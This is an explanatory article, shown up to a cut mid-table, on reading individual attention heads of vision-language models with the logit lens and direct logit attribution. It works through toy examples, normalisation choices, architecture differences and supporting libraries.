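# Logit-lens readouts of attention heads in vision-language models

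## Background: how a vision-language model answers, and what the logit lens does

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Open VLMs such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL, Gemma 3 and Molmo usually join an image encoder to a language model, which writes the answer. For the answer to depend on the image, information has to move from the image part of the input to the position where the model predicts its next word. Attention heads move this information, and a mid-sized model has several hundred of them.

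The logit lens interprets a model's internal vectors as words. A language model ends with a matrix that turns its last internal vector into a score for each entry in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies that matrix to an earlier vector. Researchers first used it on the complete internal state of text-only models. When applied to the output of a single attention head, it ranks words by how strongly that output favours them.

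*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studies ten open models using a simple task. The model is shown a photograph, for example of a dog, and asked, "What is the main object in the image?" The prompt then asks for a single-word answer and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, whose last token is a colon. (A token is a word or word fragment from the model's fixed vocabulary.) A model that succeeds produces "dog" next. The wording of the prompt doesn't reveal the answer, so the model has to get it from the image. Because the answer is one word, the experimenter can track the score of the token "dog" instead of judging a paragraph of text.

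### From photograph to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5, one of the models in that study, has three parts (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024). The image encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The language model is Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. A small network called an adapter converts the encoder's output into input for the language model.

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software crops the picture to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. At 336 pixels a side, with patches 14 pixels wide, this makes a 24 by 24 grid. The encoder returns one vector for each patch. Patches exchange information inside the encoder, so the vector for a patch of grass can also hold information about a dog elsewhere in the picture. Kim and colleagues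 found that a few background patches contributed to the answer, and they suggest this exchange as one possible explanation.

CLIP's vectors do not fit the language model's input space, so the adapter has to translate them. The adapter was a single trainable matrix in the original LLaVA, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), and is a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, LLaVA's developers trained the adapter on captioned images, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen, so that the language model could reconstruct the captions. This training pushes the adapter to produce vectors that the language model can use, but they need not match the vector of any actual word. Kim and colleagues accordingly describe image tokens as soft prompts without an explicit meaning of their own.

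The adapter's outputs are the image tokens. The model places all 576 of them in one sequence with the text vectors (about twenty for the dog question), and the language model then processes both kinds the same way.

### Layers, heads and the residual stream

The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that share a design but have different weights. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one position in the sequence to another. The MLP transforms each position separately, so it can process the information the heads have moved there but cannot bring in information from other positions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, has 28 layers of 28 heads each, or 784 heads. *Counting Circuits* (2026), a study of visual reasoning in vision-language models, reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents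 each position by 3,584 numbers and has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the dog prompt, the image comes before the question, so the image tokens pass through every layer without any influence from the question, and the later text positions have to pick out what is relevant. The most important of these is the answer position, the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts "dog".

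At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; every head and every MLP reads from it and adds its output back into it. Write $x_i^0$ for the vector with which position $i$ enters the first layer, $o_i^{l,h}$ for the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_i^l$ for the output of that layer's MLP. After $L$ layers the stream is

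$$x_i^L = x_i^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_h o_i^{l,h} + m_i^l\right).$$

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this view central because it breaks the computation into contributions from individual components.

The outputs of the heads in one layer add up. Attention is usually described as stacking the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to cutting the matrix into blocks, one per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products. A single head's contribution to the residual stream in a given run is therefore an exact quantity. However, one cannot work out the effect of deleting the head by subtracting its contribution from the sum, because later heads and MLPs take the stream as input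 and their outputs would change too.

A head computes its output with four weight matrices:

- The query matrix turns the vector at the receiving position into a query, a short vector that determines which other positions will count as relevant.
- The key matrix turns the vector at each available position into a key. The head takes the dot product of the query with every key, and a softmax, which rescales scores into positive weights that sum to one, gives the attention weights.
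- The value matrix $W_V$ extracts from each position the content that the head will move.
- The output projection $W_O$ maps the weighted mix of values back to the width of the residual stream.

Leaving aside the normalisation at the start of each layer, the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ at position $i$ is

$$o_i^{l,h} = W_O^{l,h} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^{l,h}\, W_V^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1}, \qquad A_{ij}^{l,h} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

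Here $A_{ij}^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, $d_{\text{head}}$ is 128. A head's value vectors also have 128 entries, so the head can write only to a subspace of at most 128 dimensions in the 3,584-dimensional residual stream. In the dog example, a head's query at the answer position might match the keys of patches on the dog's face. The head would then multiply the values from those patches by $W_O$ and add the result to the residual stream at the answer position.

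After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the answer position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each vocabulary token. This gives the logits, or raw scores, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The logit of "dog" is the dot product of the normalised final vector with the row for "dog". Because the final vector is a sum, the logit is also a sum if the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed, with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the starting vector.

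### How the logit lens began

The lens comes from work on text alone. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, mainly in a version with 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses one matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start, and the transpose of the same matrix to turn vectors into scores at the end. The vectors at both ends therefore make sense as words. nostalgebraist tried the conversion on the vectors in between. In the notation of Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, the operation on an internal vector $a$ is

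$$\text{LogitLens}(a) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(a)\big),$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation.

Most of the results were readable. On a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, somewhat later layers gave words of the right general type, and the guesses then improved until they settled towards the model's actual prediction. After the fragment "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" at an intermediate layer and "oregressive" at the final one. After "model with 175", the top guess changed from "million" to a comma, which matched the model's prediction but not the true continuation, "billion". In most cases, the token the model finally chose already ranked high by the middle layers.

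nostalgebraist noted that none of this had to work. A model could carry out the same computation while rotating its vectors arbitrarily at each layer, and the output matrix would then produce gibberish. Two features of GPT-2 make that unlikely. Each layer adds to its input and does not replace it, which tends to keep the coordinates the same from layer to layer. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few large ones.

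The input seemed to disappear after the first layer, which puzzled the author. If changes are gradual, early layers should decode to the input token and late layers to the output, with a slow exchange in the middle. Yet GPT-2 could still copy from the input. In a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word rose to the top of the ranking only in the last few layers. The model had kept the word in some form that barely showed up in the lens's readout.

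Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input as well as the output. By this measure, the jump after the first layer was much smaller. Input tokens often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, so they were far from lost, though too low to appear in a list of top guesses. The first "plasma" was especially well preserved. nostalgebraist thought this arguably resolved some of the confusion. The result also supports a caveat in the original post, that the lens shows only part of the information in a vector. In 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook that tried the lens on more models and looked at attention and MLP blocks separately. Some of these models became much easier to read with a modified decoder.

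To apply the formula to a single head instead of an attention block, we replace $a$ with the head's output $o_i^{l,h}$, which gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The formula produces such a ranking for any vector of the right width, even one that has nothing to do with words. In GPT-2, the stream at every position starts as the vector of a word, but an image token's stream does not. The assumption that its coordinates line up with the vocabulary is therefore more doubtful at image tokens than at the answer position, where the model has to produce a word.

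### Attention, output and answer

An attention map lays the weights $A_{ij}$ over the photograph to show where a head attends. It doesn't show what the head writes or what the model finally says, though the three are easy to confuse. If the dog's face lights up, that doesn't establish that the head has recognised the dog and passed this on, because the weights are only one factor in the formula for the head's output. The other is the product $W_O W_V$, the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes once it attends to a given vector.

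Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *See What You Are Told* that attention weights can be misleading. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they found that the same irrelevant image tokens draw strong attention whatever word the model is processing, whether "knife" or "cup". The vectors of these "visual sink tokens" have extreme values in a few fixed dimensions. The token at the start of a text has extreme values in the same dimensions, and language models are also known to attend to it heavily for reasons unrelated to meaning. When Kang and colleagues removed the visual sink tokens, performance did not drop significantly.

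As a partial remedy, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each transformed vector after weighting, instead of the weight alone. In an invented example, a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a sink token whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to the dog's ear, whose transformed vector has length 5. The ear then contributes a vector of length 0.5 and the sink one of length 0.06, although the sink is six times brighter on the attention map. A readout is still needed to find which words the vector favours, because length does not show this.

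One can also hold the OV matrix fixed and change only where a head attends. Feucht and colleagues did this with a group of heads that Qwen3-VL-8B uses to transcribe text in images. When they forced these heads to attend to a bird's wing, the model produced "feathers".

A strong output from one head does not determine the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 head outputs and 28 MLP outputs at the answer position, and later layers can cancel or transform what a head writes. Lincroft and colleagues warn that a token that ranks highest at an intermediate layer may not still do so at the final layer. The model may also rely on information that never appears among the top tokens. For example, a head could contribute heavily to the answer "dog" by writing a vector that decodes to nothing recognisable but that a later MLP converts into the word. The answer also seems to depend on many heads. When Kim and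 colleagues cut off single heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B from the image, in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit.

The same researchers applied the logit lens to the heads that their method ranked as most important, and some of the resulting word lists clearly matched the model's answer. When a head's output decodes to "dog", the calculation shows that the head has added a vector closer to the unembedding row for "dog" than to the rows for other words. It does not show that the head got this from the patches showing the dog, or that the model would have answered differently without it. Barez and colleagues make this distinction, and treat decoded tokens as at most information that can be recovered from a vector, which the model may or may not use. Testing the claim about the patches takes more than one photograph, because a head that favours "dog" for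 any picture of an animal would give the same reading here.

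## Computing the readout for a single head

To find out which words one head favours as a model answers the dog question, one runs the model once, saves a vector from inside the head's layer and does the remaining arithmetic afterwards. The steps are:

1. Choose the position. To study how the model answers, this is normally the answer position. To study what a head adds to the model's representation of one patch, it is the image token for that patch.
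2. Run the model and save the head's weighted values at that position, $z = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$.
3. Multiply $z$ by the head's own slice of the output projection. The result is the head output $o$, which is as wide as the residual stream.
4. Normalise $o$: divide it by a scale and multiply it by the learned weights of the model's final normalisation.
5. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each vocabulary token.
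6. Read the scores as logits, sort them into ranks or turn them into probabilities with a softmax.

Feucht and colleagues follow these steps at the last position to get the probability of one known word, then score each head by averaging that probability over many images.

In step 1, the prompt should make the answer the next word the model produces. Otherwise, a chat model might begin its reply with "The main object is", and the heads at the answer position would be contributing to the word "The". Kim and colleagues avoid this by asking for a single word. Feucht and colleagues, who ask models to transcribe a word in a picture, start the model's reply with "Word:" so that the transcription has to come next. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, use unfinished sentences, such as "The wolf is howling at the" with a picture of a wolf howling at the sun.

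Step 2 is easy to get wrong in code. Most implementations apply the full output matrix to all the heads at once, in a module usually named `o_proj` in the Hugging Face library. The vector to save is the module's input, because the output is already the sum over all heads in the layer and can't be separated by head afterward.

In the following pseudocode, `W_O` is the output matrix of the head's layer, `g` holds the learned weights of the final normalisation and heads count from zero:

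```
z_all   = saved input of o_proj at position i    # all heads, end to end
x_final = saved residual stream at position i, before the final norm

cols = h*d_head : (h+1)*d_head                   # entries of head h
o    = W_O[:, cols] @ z_all[cols]                # head output

rms(v) = sqrt(mean(v*v) + eps)
own    = W_U @ (g * o / rms(o))                  # normalised by itself
direct = W_U @ (g * o / rms(x_final))            # share of the true logits

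top_words = ten tokens with the highest scores in own
probs     = softmax(own)
```

### Which scale to divide by

The last two products in the pseudocode differ only in the number they divide by. The language models in LLaVA, Qwen-VL and Gemma 3 end with root-mean-square normalisation, which is

$$\text{norm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{s(x)}, \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

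Here $d$ is the width of the stream, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The model applies this function to the complete residual stream. A single head's output has a different magnitude, so one can divide it either by its own root mean square, $s(o)$, or by the one the model used for the final residual, $s(x^L)$.

A toy model makes the difference visible. Its residual stream has three entries, its heads have two, and its vocabulary consists of "dog", "cat" and "tree". All learned norm weights are 1, and we ignore $\varepsilon$. At the answer position one head has the weighted values $(2, 1)$. The rows of its slice of the output projection are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so the head output is

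$$o = (2,\; 1,\; 2-1) = (2, 1, 1).$$

The unembedding rows are $(1,0,1)$ for "dog", $(0,1,1)$ for "cat" and $(-1,1,0)$ for "tree". Taking dot products gives raw logits of 3, 2 and −1.

The head output has a root mean square of $\sqrt{(4+1+1)/3} = 1.414$. Dividing by this number turns the logits into 2.121, 1.414 and −0.707, and a softmax over them gives "dog" a probability of about 64%. This is the standard logit lens. It treats the head output as if it were the whole final residual, so it shows what the model would predict if its final vector pointed in this head's direction, regardless of the head output's actual size.

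### Direct logit attribution

Dividing by the scale of the final residual instead gives direct logit attribution, which splits the model's true logit into one part for each component. Write $u_v$ for the unembedding row of token $v$ and $s$ for $s(x_i^L)$, the scale at position $i$ in this particular run. The model's logit for $v$ is

$$y_v = u_v \cdot \frac{g \odot x_i^L}{s}.$$

Once the run is over, $s$ is just a number. Multiplying by $g$ and taking the dot product with $u_v$ are both linear operations, which means that we can apply them to each component's share of $x_i^L$ and add up the results:

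$$y_v = \frac{u_v \cdot (g \odot x_i^0)}{s} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_h \frac{u_v \cdot (g \odot o_i^{l,h})}{s} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{u_v \cdot (g \odot m_i^l)}{s}.$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the right-hand side has 813 terms, and the equation is exact apart from rounding. If the output projection has a bias, that bias adds one more term per layer, which belongs to no head. Older models such as GPT-2 use layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the derivation still works, with the learned bias as a separate constant.

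Suppose the toy model's final residual is $(6,3,2)$. Its root mean square is $\sqrt{49/3} = 4.041$. The other components together must have written $(4,2,1)$, and the logits split as follows.

| | dog | cat | tree | dog minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, raw | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Head, divided by its own scale (1.414) | 2.121 | 1.414 | −0.707 | 0.707 |
| Head, divided by the final scale (4.041) | 0.742 | 0.495 | −0.247 | 0.247 |
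| Everything else, divided by the final scale | 1.237 | 0.742 | −0.495 | 0.495 |
| Final logits of the model | 1.979 | 1.237 | −0.742 | 0.742 |

The head contributes 0.247 of the final 0.742 gap between "dog" and "cat", or one third. The full model gives "dog" a probability of 65%, and the head's own readout gives it 64%. Someone who saw only these percentages might wrongly conclude that the head accounts for the entire answer.

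Now shrink the head output a hundredfold, to $(0.02, 0.01, 0.01)$. Its own root mean square shrinks by the same factor, and the first reading is still 64% for "dog". With the final scale held at 4.041, the head's contribution to the gap falls a hundredfold, to 0.0025. A list of top words therefore cannot distinguish a head that writes a great deal from one that writes almost nothing. (In real models $\varepsilon$ breaks the invariance slightly, but only for head outputs whose mean square is as tiny as $\varepsilon$ itself.)

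The words are in the same order in the first three rows of the table because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The choice of scale does affect probabilities and comparisons between heads. The learned weights $g$ can also change the order of the words. If the toy model's weights were $(0.2, 1, 1)$ instead of $(1,1,1)$, the head's raw scores would become 1.4 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", so "cat" would rank first.

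Direct attribution accounts for the run that took place, but it doesn't predict what would happen without the head. One reason, given in Section 1, is that later layers would respond to the change. The toy model shows another, which applies even to a head in the last layer. The head made the whole vector longer, so the final normalisation shrank every component more. Without the head, the final residual would be $(4,2,1)$, with a root mean square of only 2.646, and the gap between "dog" and "cat" would be $2/2.646 = 0.756$. The gap would grow slightly, although the attribution credited the head with a third of it. This effect is exaggerated here because one head makes up a large part of a three-number stream. In a model with hundreds of heads it should usually be small.

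The same linearity makes it possible to trace a head's contribution back to the positions it attended to. In the toy example, suppose the values $(2,1)$ came from two patches, each with an attention weight of 0.5. A patch on the dog's face has the value vector $(3,1)$, and a patch of grass has $(1,1)$. The face patch contributes 2.5 to the raw logit of "dog" and 1.5 to that of "cat", while the grass patch contributes 0.5 to each. All of the head's preference for "dog" over "cat" therefore comes through the face patch, even though the two patches look equally bright on the attention map. This calculation requires the attention weights and each patch's value vector, not just the weighted sum.

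Reading a head's output *at* the image token for the face patch is a different operation, which shows what the head wrote into that token's own residual stream. Direct attribution has little use there, because the "true logits" at an image token would predict the token that follows a patch, and developers do not usually train models to predict this. The readout at image tokens therefore normally has to use the head vector normalised by itself.

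### Logits, differences and probabilities

A softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 103, 102 and 99 give the same probabilities as 3, 2 and −1, so a raw logit of 3 for "dog" can't be interpreted without the logits of other words. Raw logits are enough to rank the vocabulary within one readout, but they are unreliable for comparing "dog" across heads or images because the offset shared by all the logits may vary.

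Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary removes that offset. The toy head's average is 4/3, so its centred scores are 1.667, 0.667 and −2.333. Kim and colleagues centre the model's final logit when they measure how much it drops after they cut heads off from the image. They then rescale the result so that 1 stands for the intact model and 0 for the model with every head cut off. Because centring is linear, one can also subtract the mean unembedding row from every row beforehand, and direct attributions will then sum to the centred logit. Centring suits an open question such as "What is the main object?", where the right answer has no obvious rival. But the average covers the whole vocabulary, including punctuation and fragments of code, so a head that favours all animal nouns equally would still get a high centred score for "dog".

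When a word has a natural rival, a logit difference is more informative. Subtracting the score of "cat" from that of "dog" cancels the offset and anything else the head does equally for both words. Ortu and colleagues need this kind of measure because their images contradict common sense. For the howling wolf, the text makes "moon" the likely word, but the image shows a sun. They apply the logit lens to every head at the last token and record which of the two words has the higher logit. Because they record only which logit is larger, the choice of scale to divide by doesn't affect the result. However, a logit difference doesn't show whether a head promotes either word. Scores of −1 for "sun" and −3 for "moon" give "sun" a lead of 2, even if thousands of other words score higher than both.

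Probabilities are easy to read and suit a display of one head's top words, but they depend heavily on scale. For the same toy head vector, a softmax over the direct contributions gives "dog" 46%, while normalising the head by itself gives 64%. With a vocabulary of realistic size, a softmax over one head's direct contributions will often be nearly flat, so ranks are more useful there. Adding probabilities from different heads also doesn't give a meaningful total. To measure how much each head contributed, we need logits divided by the final scale, either centred or as a difference.

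### Choosing the answer token

The score for "dog" is computed from one row of the unembedding matrix, but several rows may represent the word. Many tokenisers use different tokens for "dog", " dog" with a leading space, and "Dog". In *transformer lens.ActivationCache*, a documentation page for the widely used interpretability library TransformerLens, the example of direct logit attribution uses the prompt "Why did the chicken cross the" and the answer " road", with a reminder to include the space. After a chat prompt that ends in a line break, the correct token may be the one without a leading space. The safest approach is to let the model answer and note the identifier of the first token it produces.

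Longer or rarer words consist of several tokens, and the answer position predicts only the first. One solution is to use only single-token words, but this can exclude many. Of the 80 object categories in COCO, a standard set of annotated photographs, Feucht and colleagues could use 56 with Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 and 51 with LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Another solution is to track the first token of each word. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a library that does this automatically, both with and without the word-start marker. For the targets "London" and "Lyon", it might track " London", "Lon", " Lyo" and "Ly". Shorter fragments are more ambiguous, since "Ly" could also begin "Lydia". To read the rest of a word, one has to append its first token to the prompt, run the model again and take the readout at the new last position.

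Synonyms pose a similar problem, since a picture of a dog might make a head favour "puppy", which a measurement restricted to "dog" would miss. Ortu and colleagues begin with sets of plausible continuations written by GPT-4o. For the wolf, one set includes "moon" and "night", and the other "sun", "daylight" and "morning". From the first set they take the most probable word when the model is given only the text, and from the second the most probable word when it is also given the image. Both choices are based on the model's final output. Picking the highest-scoring synonym separately for each head would make every head look more relevant than it is, because the maximum over many words tends to be high by chance.

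One can also keep the whole set and add its members' probabilities, which gives the probability that the next token is any one of them. The sum of their logits doesn't give this probability and would grow with the number of synonyms. For direct attribution, which has to remain linear, one can average the set's unembedding rows and use the average as a single token's row.

Some heads give high scores to the right concept in another language. When Feucht and colleagues decoded vectors from Qwen3-VL models, the words were often Chinese, which they attribute to the models' Chinese origin. Searching only for "dog" would therefore underestimate such a head. Adding translations requires some caution, though, because a translation may not cover the same things as the English word. In a picture with a mobile phone and a landline, Feucht and colleagues found that the English "phone" scored highly at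 both objects, while one Chinese word picked out only the mobile and another only the landline.

### What changes with the architecture

The steps above assume a plain transformer, and current VLMs differ from one in ways that can make a readout wrong without causing an error message. One check is to add up the direct logit attribution terms for all components. If the sum differs from the model's actual logit by more than rounding error, something is missing. The check works best in 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding errors can accumulate when several hundred 16-bit numbers are added.

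Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory, is the most common departure from standard multi-head attention. NVIDIA's *Gemma 3 VL (Vision-Language)* lists it for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, with four groups. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 28 heads share four value matrices, so each matrix serves seven heads. The readout doesn't change, because each head still has its own query, and therefore its own attention weights and weighted values, as well as its own slice of the output projection. The sharing matters when one builds an OV matrix from the weights. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, heads 0 to 6 need the first value matrix, heads 7 to 13 the second, and so on.

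The model's configuration file gives the width of each head, which is not always the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads. That division gives the correct width for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 128. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 has 16 heads per layer and a stream 3,840 wide, so the division gives 240, but its heads have 256 entries each. Code that uses 240 will run, but from the second head onwards each slice will mix parts of two heads.

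Gemma 3 requires a further change to the calculation. It normalises the combined output of the attention block before adding it to the residual stream, and does the same with the output of the MLP. The vector that head $h$ in layer $l$ really adds is therefore

$$\tilde{o}_i^{l,h} = \frac{p^l \odot o_i^{l,h}}{s\!\left(\sum_{h'} o_i^{l,h'}\right)},$$

where $p^l$ holds the learned weights of this extra normalisation. The denominator depends on all the heads in the layer, so one head's contribution shrinks when its neighbours write more. To obtain a correct attribution, one has to save the scale of the whole block and use $\tilde{o}$ in place of $o$. If the head is normalised by itself, the denominator cancels but $p^l$ does not. Leaving it out can put the words in the wrong order. OLMo 2, a text model from the institute that also develops Molmo, likewise normalises after attention, so it is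 worth checking which language model a given version of Molmo contains.

Gemma's normalisation also multiplies by one plus the stored weight, so $g$ in the formulas above is one plus the number in the file. Its embedding module multiplies text embeddings by the square root of the stream's width, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma3_multimodal module*. The starting vector $x_i^0$ in the attribution sum has to be the one after this multiplication, with the factor applied only once.

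Qwen3-VL uses a design called DeepStack, which takes features from three intermediate levels of the image encoder and adds them to the image tokens' residual streams in the first three layers of the language model. The sum that makes up the final residual at an image token therefore has three extra terms that come from neither heads nor MLPs. The sum at the answer position has no such terms because DeepStack adds nothing there. But heads in later layers can draw on image features that were absent from the image tokens when they entered the first layer, so those initial vectors don't contain everything the language model receives from the image.

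Models also differ in whether their unembedding matrix is separate from their input embedding matrix. Of the four models that Feucht and colleagues examined, only Qwen3-VL-2B uses the same matrix for both, as GPT-2 does. For the other three, code that uses the embedding matrix in place of the unembedding matrix will still produce a ranking of real words, but the ranking will be wrong.

### Software

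A few lines of PyTorch are enough to obtain a head readout from any VLM with published weights. PyTorch lets the user attach a function, called a hook, to any module to inspect its input. A hook on the input of `o_proj` in each layer captures the weighted values of every head, and a hook on the input of the final normalisation captures the final residual. Several libraries automate this process, but only some give access to individual heads.

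TransformerLens originally re-implemented every model in its own code, which slowed support for new ones and risked small discrepancies. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) introduced a replacement, TransformerBridge, which keeps the Hugging Face version of a model and adds uniform hooks around it. TransformerBridge supports 48 architectures, including LLaVA, and the library has an adapter for the VLM versions of Gemma 3. The library's *transformer_lens.benchmarks.multimodal* module tests whether it can save internal vectors during a run with an image, including vectors from the image encoder where hooks exist.

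*Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* documents that TransformerLens' cache of saved vectors can split the residual stream into individual heads and MLP neurons and attribute logits to them. The same page describes the cache as designed for the older loader, so anyone using it through the bridge should confirm that the parts add up. Code written for the older loader may also give different readings through the bridge. The older loader merged the learned norm weights into the neighbouring matrices and centred the unembedding matrix by default. The bridge keeps the original weights unless the user turns on a compatibility mode, so old code that multiplies a head output directly by the unembedding matrix would now leave out $g$.

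nnterp, the library that Dumas describes, is a layer on top of NNsight, another tool that works directly on Hugging Face models. It gives modules the same names across architectures, includes a ready-made logit lens, and Dumas tested it with the VLM class of Gemma 3. It exposes the inputs and outputs of attention blocks, and for many models the attention weights too. In the 2025 version, access to queries, keys and values was still future work. The block output is the sum over heads, so for a head readout one has to go down to NNsight itself and take the input of the output projection. nnterp also checks basic properties when it loads a model, such as the shapes of outputs. Dumas gives an example of why this helps: a 2025 release of Hugging Face's library changed the format in which Llama and Qwen layers return their results, and this silently broke many interpretability experiments.

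VLM-Lens covers a wider range of VLMs. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 base models, including LLaVA, Molmo, Qwen2-VL and Pixtral, but not Gemma 3 or Qwen3-VL. The user names modules in a configuration file, and the toolkit stores their outputs in a database along with the image and the prompt. This works well for comparing layers across models. Like any tool that stores module outputs, however, it can't isolate a single head, because the output of `o_proj` is already summed over heads. Users can override the toolkit's default forward pass, and a modified version could store the input to `o_proj` instead.

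*Attention Lens* (2023) takes a different approach, training lenses for the heads of GPT-2 Small instead of using the model's own unembedding matrix.

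## Ranking heads over many images

Qwen2.5-VL-7B produces 784 head readouts for one dog photograph, and a few of those word lists may contain "dog" by chance. Other heads may tend to list "dog" whatever the photograph shows. Researchers therefore compute readouts over a whole dataset and rank the heads by a score to find the ones that matter.

The simplest score is the average logit or probability that a head's readout gives to the right word. Feucht and colleagues use a score of this kind for text-reading heads (Section 5). *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for whole concepts as a baseline, averaging the logits of all country names, for example.

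Ranking heads by their mean contribution to the correct word's logit favours heads that make large contributions, whether or not these depend on the image. Suppose half the photographs show dogs and half show cats. Head A adds 3 to the logit of "dog" for every photograph and nothing to "cat". Head B adds 1 to the logit of the correct word. Head A averages 1.5 for the correct word and head B averages 1, so head A ranks higher even though its output is the same for every photograph. Subtracting the contribution to the wrong word's logit before averaging gives head A a score of 0 and head B a score of 1.

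Averaging probabilities has a different bias, because a softmax can turn a moderate lead in logits into near certainty, so a handful of images can supply most of a head's average. Both averages also tend to favour late layers, where vectors are easier to decode into words, and both miss heads whose output a later MLP converts into the answer. Kim and colleagues use a regression to rank heads by their effect on the answer, without decoding anything into words (Section 8).

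### Head Pursuit

Basile and colleagues look for a small set of words that accounts for a head's outputs over the entire dataset. They stack the outputs in a matrix $H$ with one row per example, each as wide as the residual stream. The unembedding matrix $D$, with its one row per token, serves as a dictionary. The aim is to find coefficients $C$ such that

$$H \approx CD,$$

where only a few columns of $C$ contain anything but zeros. All the examples therefore share the same few tokens, but each combines them in its own proportions.

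The algorithm, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP), comes from signal processing. It adds one token at a time and never removes one. It starts with an empty set of tokens $S^0$ and a remainder $R^0 = H$, and repeats three steps:

1. Choose the token whose row lines up best with the remainder, summed over all $n$ examples:
$$p^t = \arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| D_j \cdot R_i^t \right|.$$
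2. Add this token to the set, $S^{t+1} = S^t \cup \{p^t\}$, and refit the coefficients of all the chosen tokens by least squares:
$$C^t = \arg\min_C \left\| H - C\,D_{S^{t+1}} \right\|_F.$$
3. Subtract the new approximation from the original outputs:
$$R^{t+1} = H - C^t D_{S^{t+1}}.$$

The norm in step 2 is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. After the refit, the remainder is orthogonal to every row chosen so far, so each new token has to account for something the earlier ones did not. The pseudocode in the original paper leaves the newest token out of the refit, so the first iteration would have nothing to fit. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on the same work, corrects the index.

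A toy dictionary shows what the refit achieves. Its rows are $(1,0,1)$ for "dog", $(1,0,0.8)$ for "puppy" and $(0,1,1)$ for "cat". A head writes $(2,0,2)$ for a dog photograph and $(0,1,1)$ for a cat photograph. In the first iteration "dog" scores $4+1=5$, "puppy" $3.6+0.8=4.4$ and "cat" $2+2=4$, so the algorithm chooses "dog". The best fit is twice the "dog" row for the first image and half of it for the second. This leaves no remainder for the first image and $(-0.5, 1, 0.5)$ for the second. Against this remainder "puppy" scores 0.1 and "cat" scores 1.5, so the algorithm adds "cat" and the fit becomes exact. Taking the top two words from the first iteration would have selected "dog" and "puppy" and missed the head's response to the cat photograph.

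With one example and one iteration, $H$ is a single vector $h$, and step 1 computes $|D_j \cdot h|$ for every token. Apart from the absolute value, this is the raw logit of Section 2. Basile and colleagues therefore describe the logit lens as a single step of matching pursuit on one example. The formula leaves out the final normalisation and its learned weights. The absolute value also lets the algorithm choose a token that the head suppresses, so the signs of the coefficients need checking before the list is read as words the head promotes.

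Basile and colleagues compared the word lists from both methods on Mistral-7B, a text-only model with 1,024 heads, using questions from the TriviaQA dataset. For the logit lens, they took the top five tokens for each question, then kept the five that appeared most often across all questions.

| Head of Mistral-7B | Head Pursuit | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 24, head 20 | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
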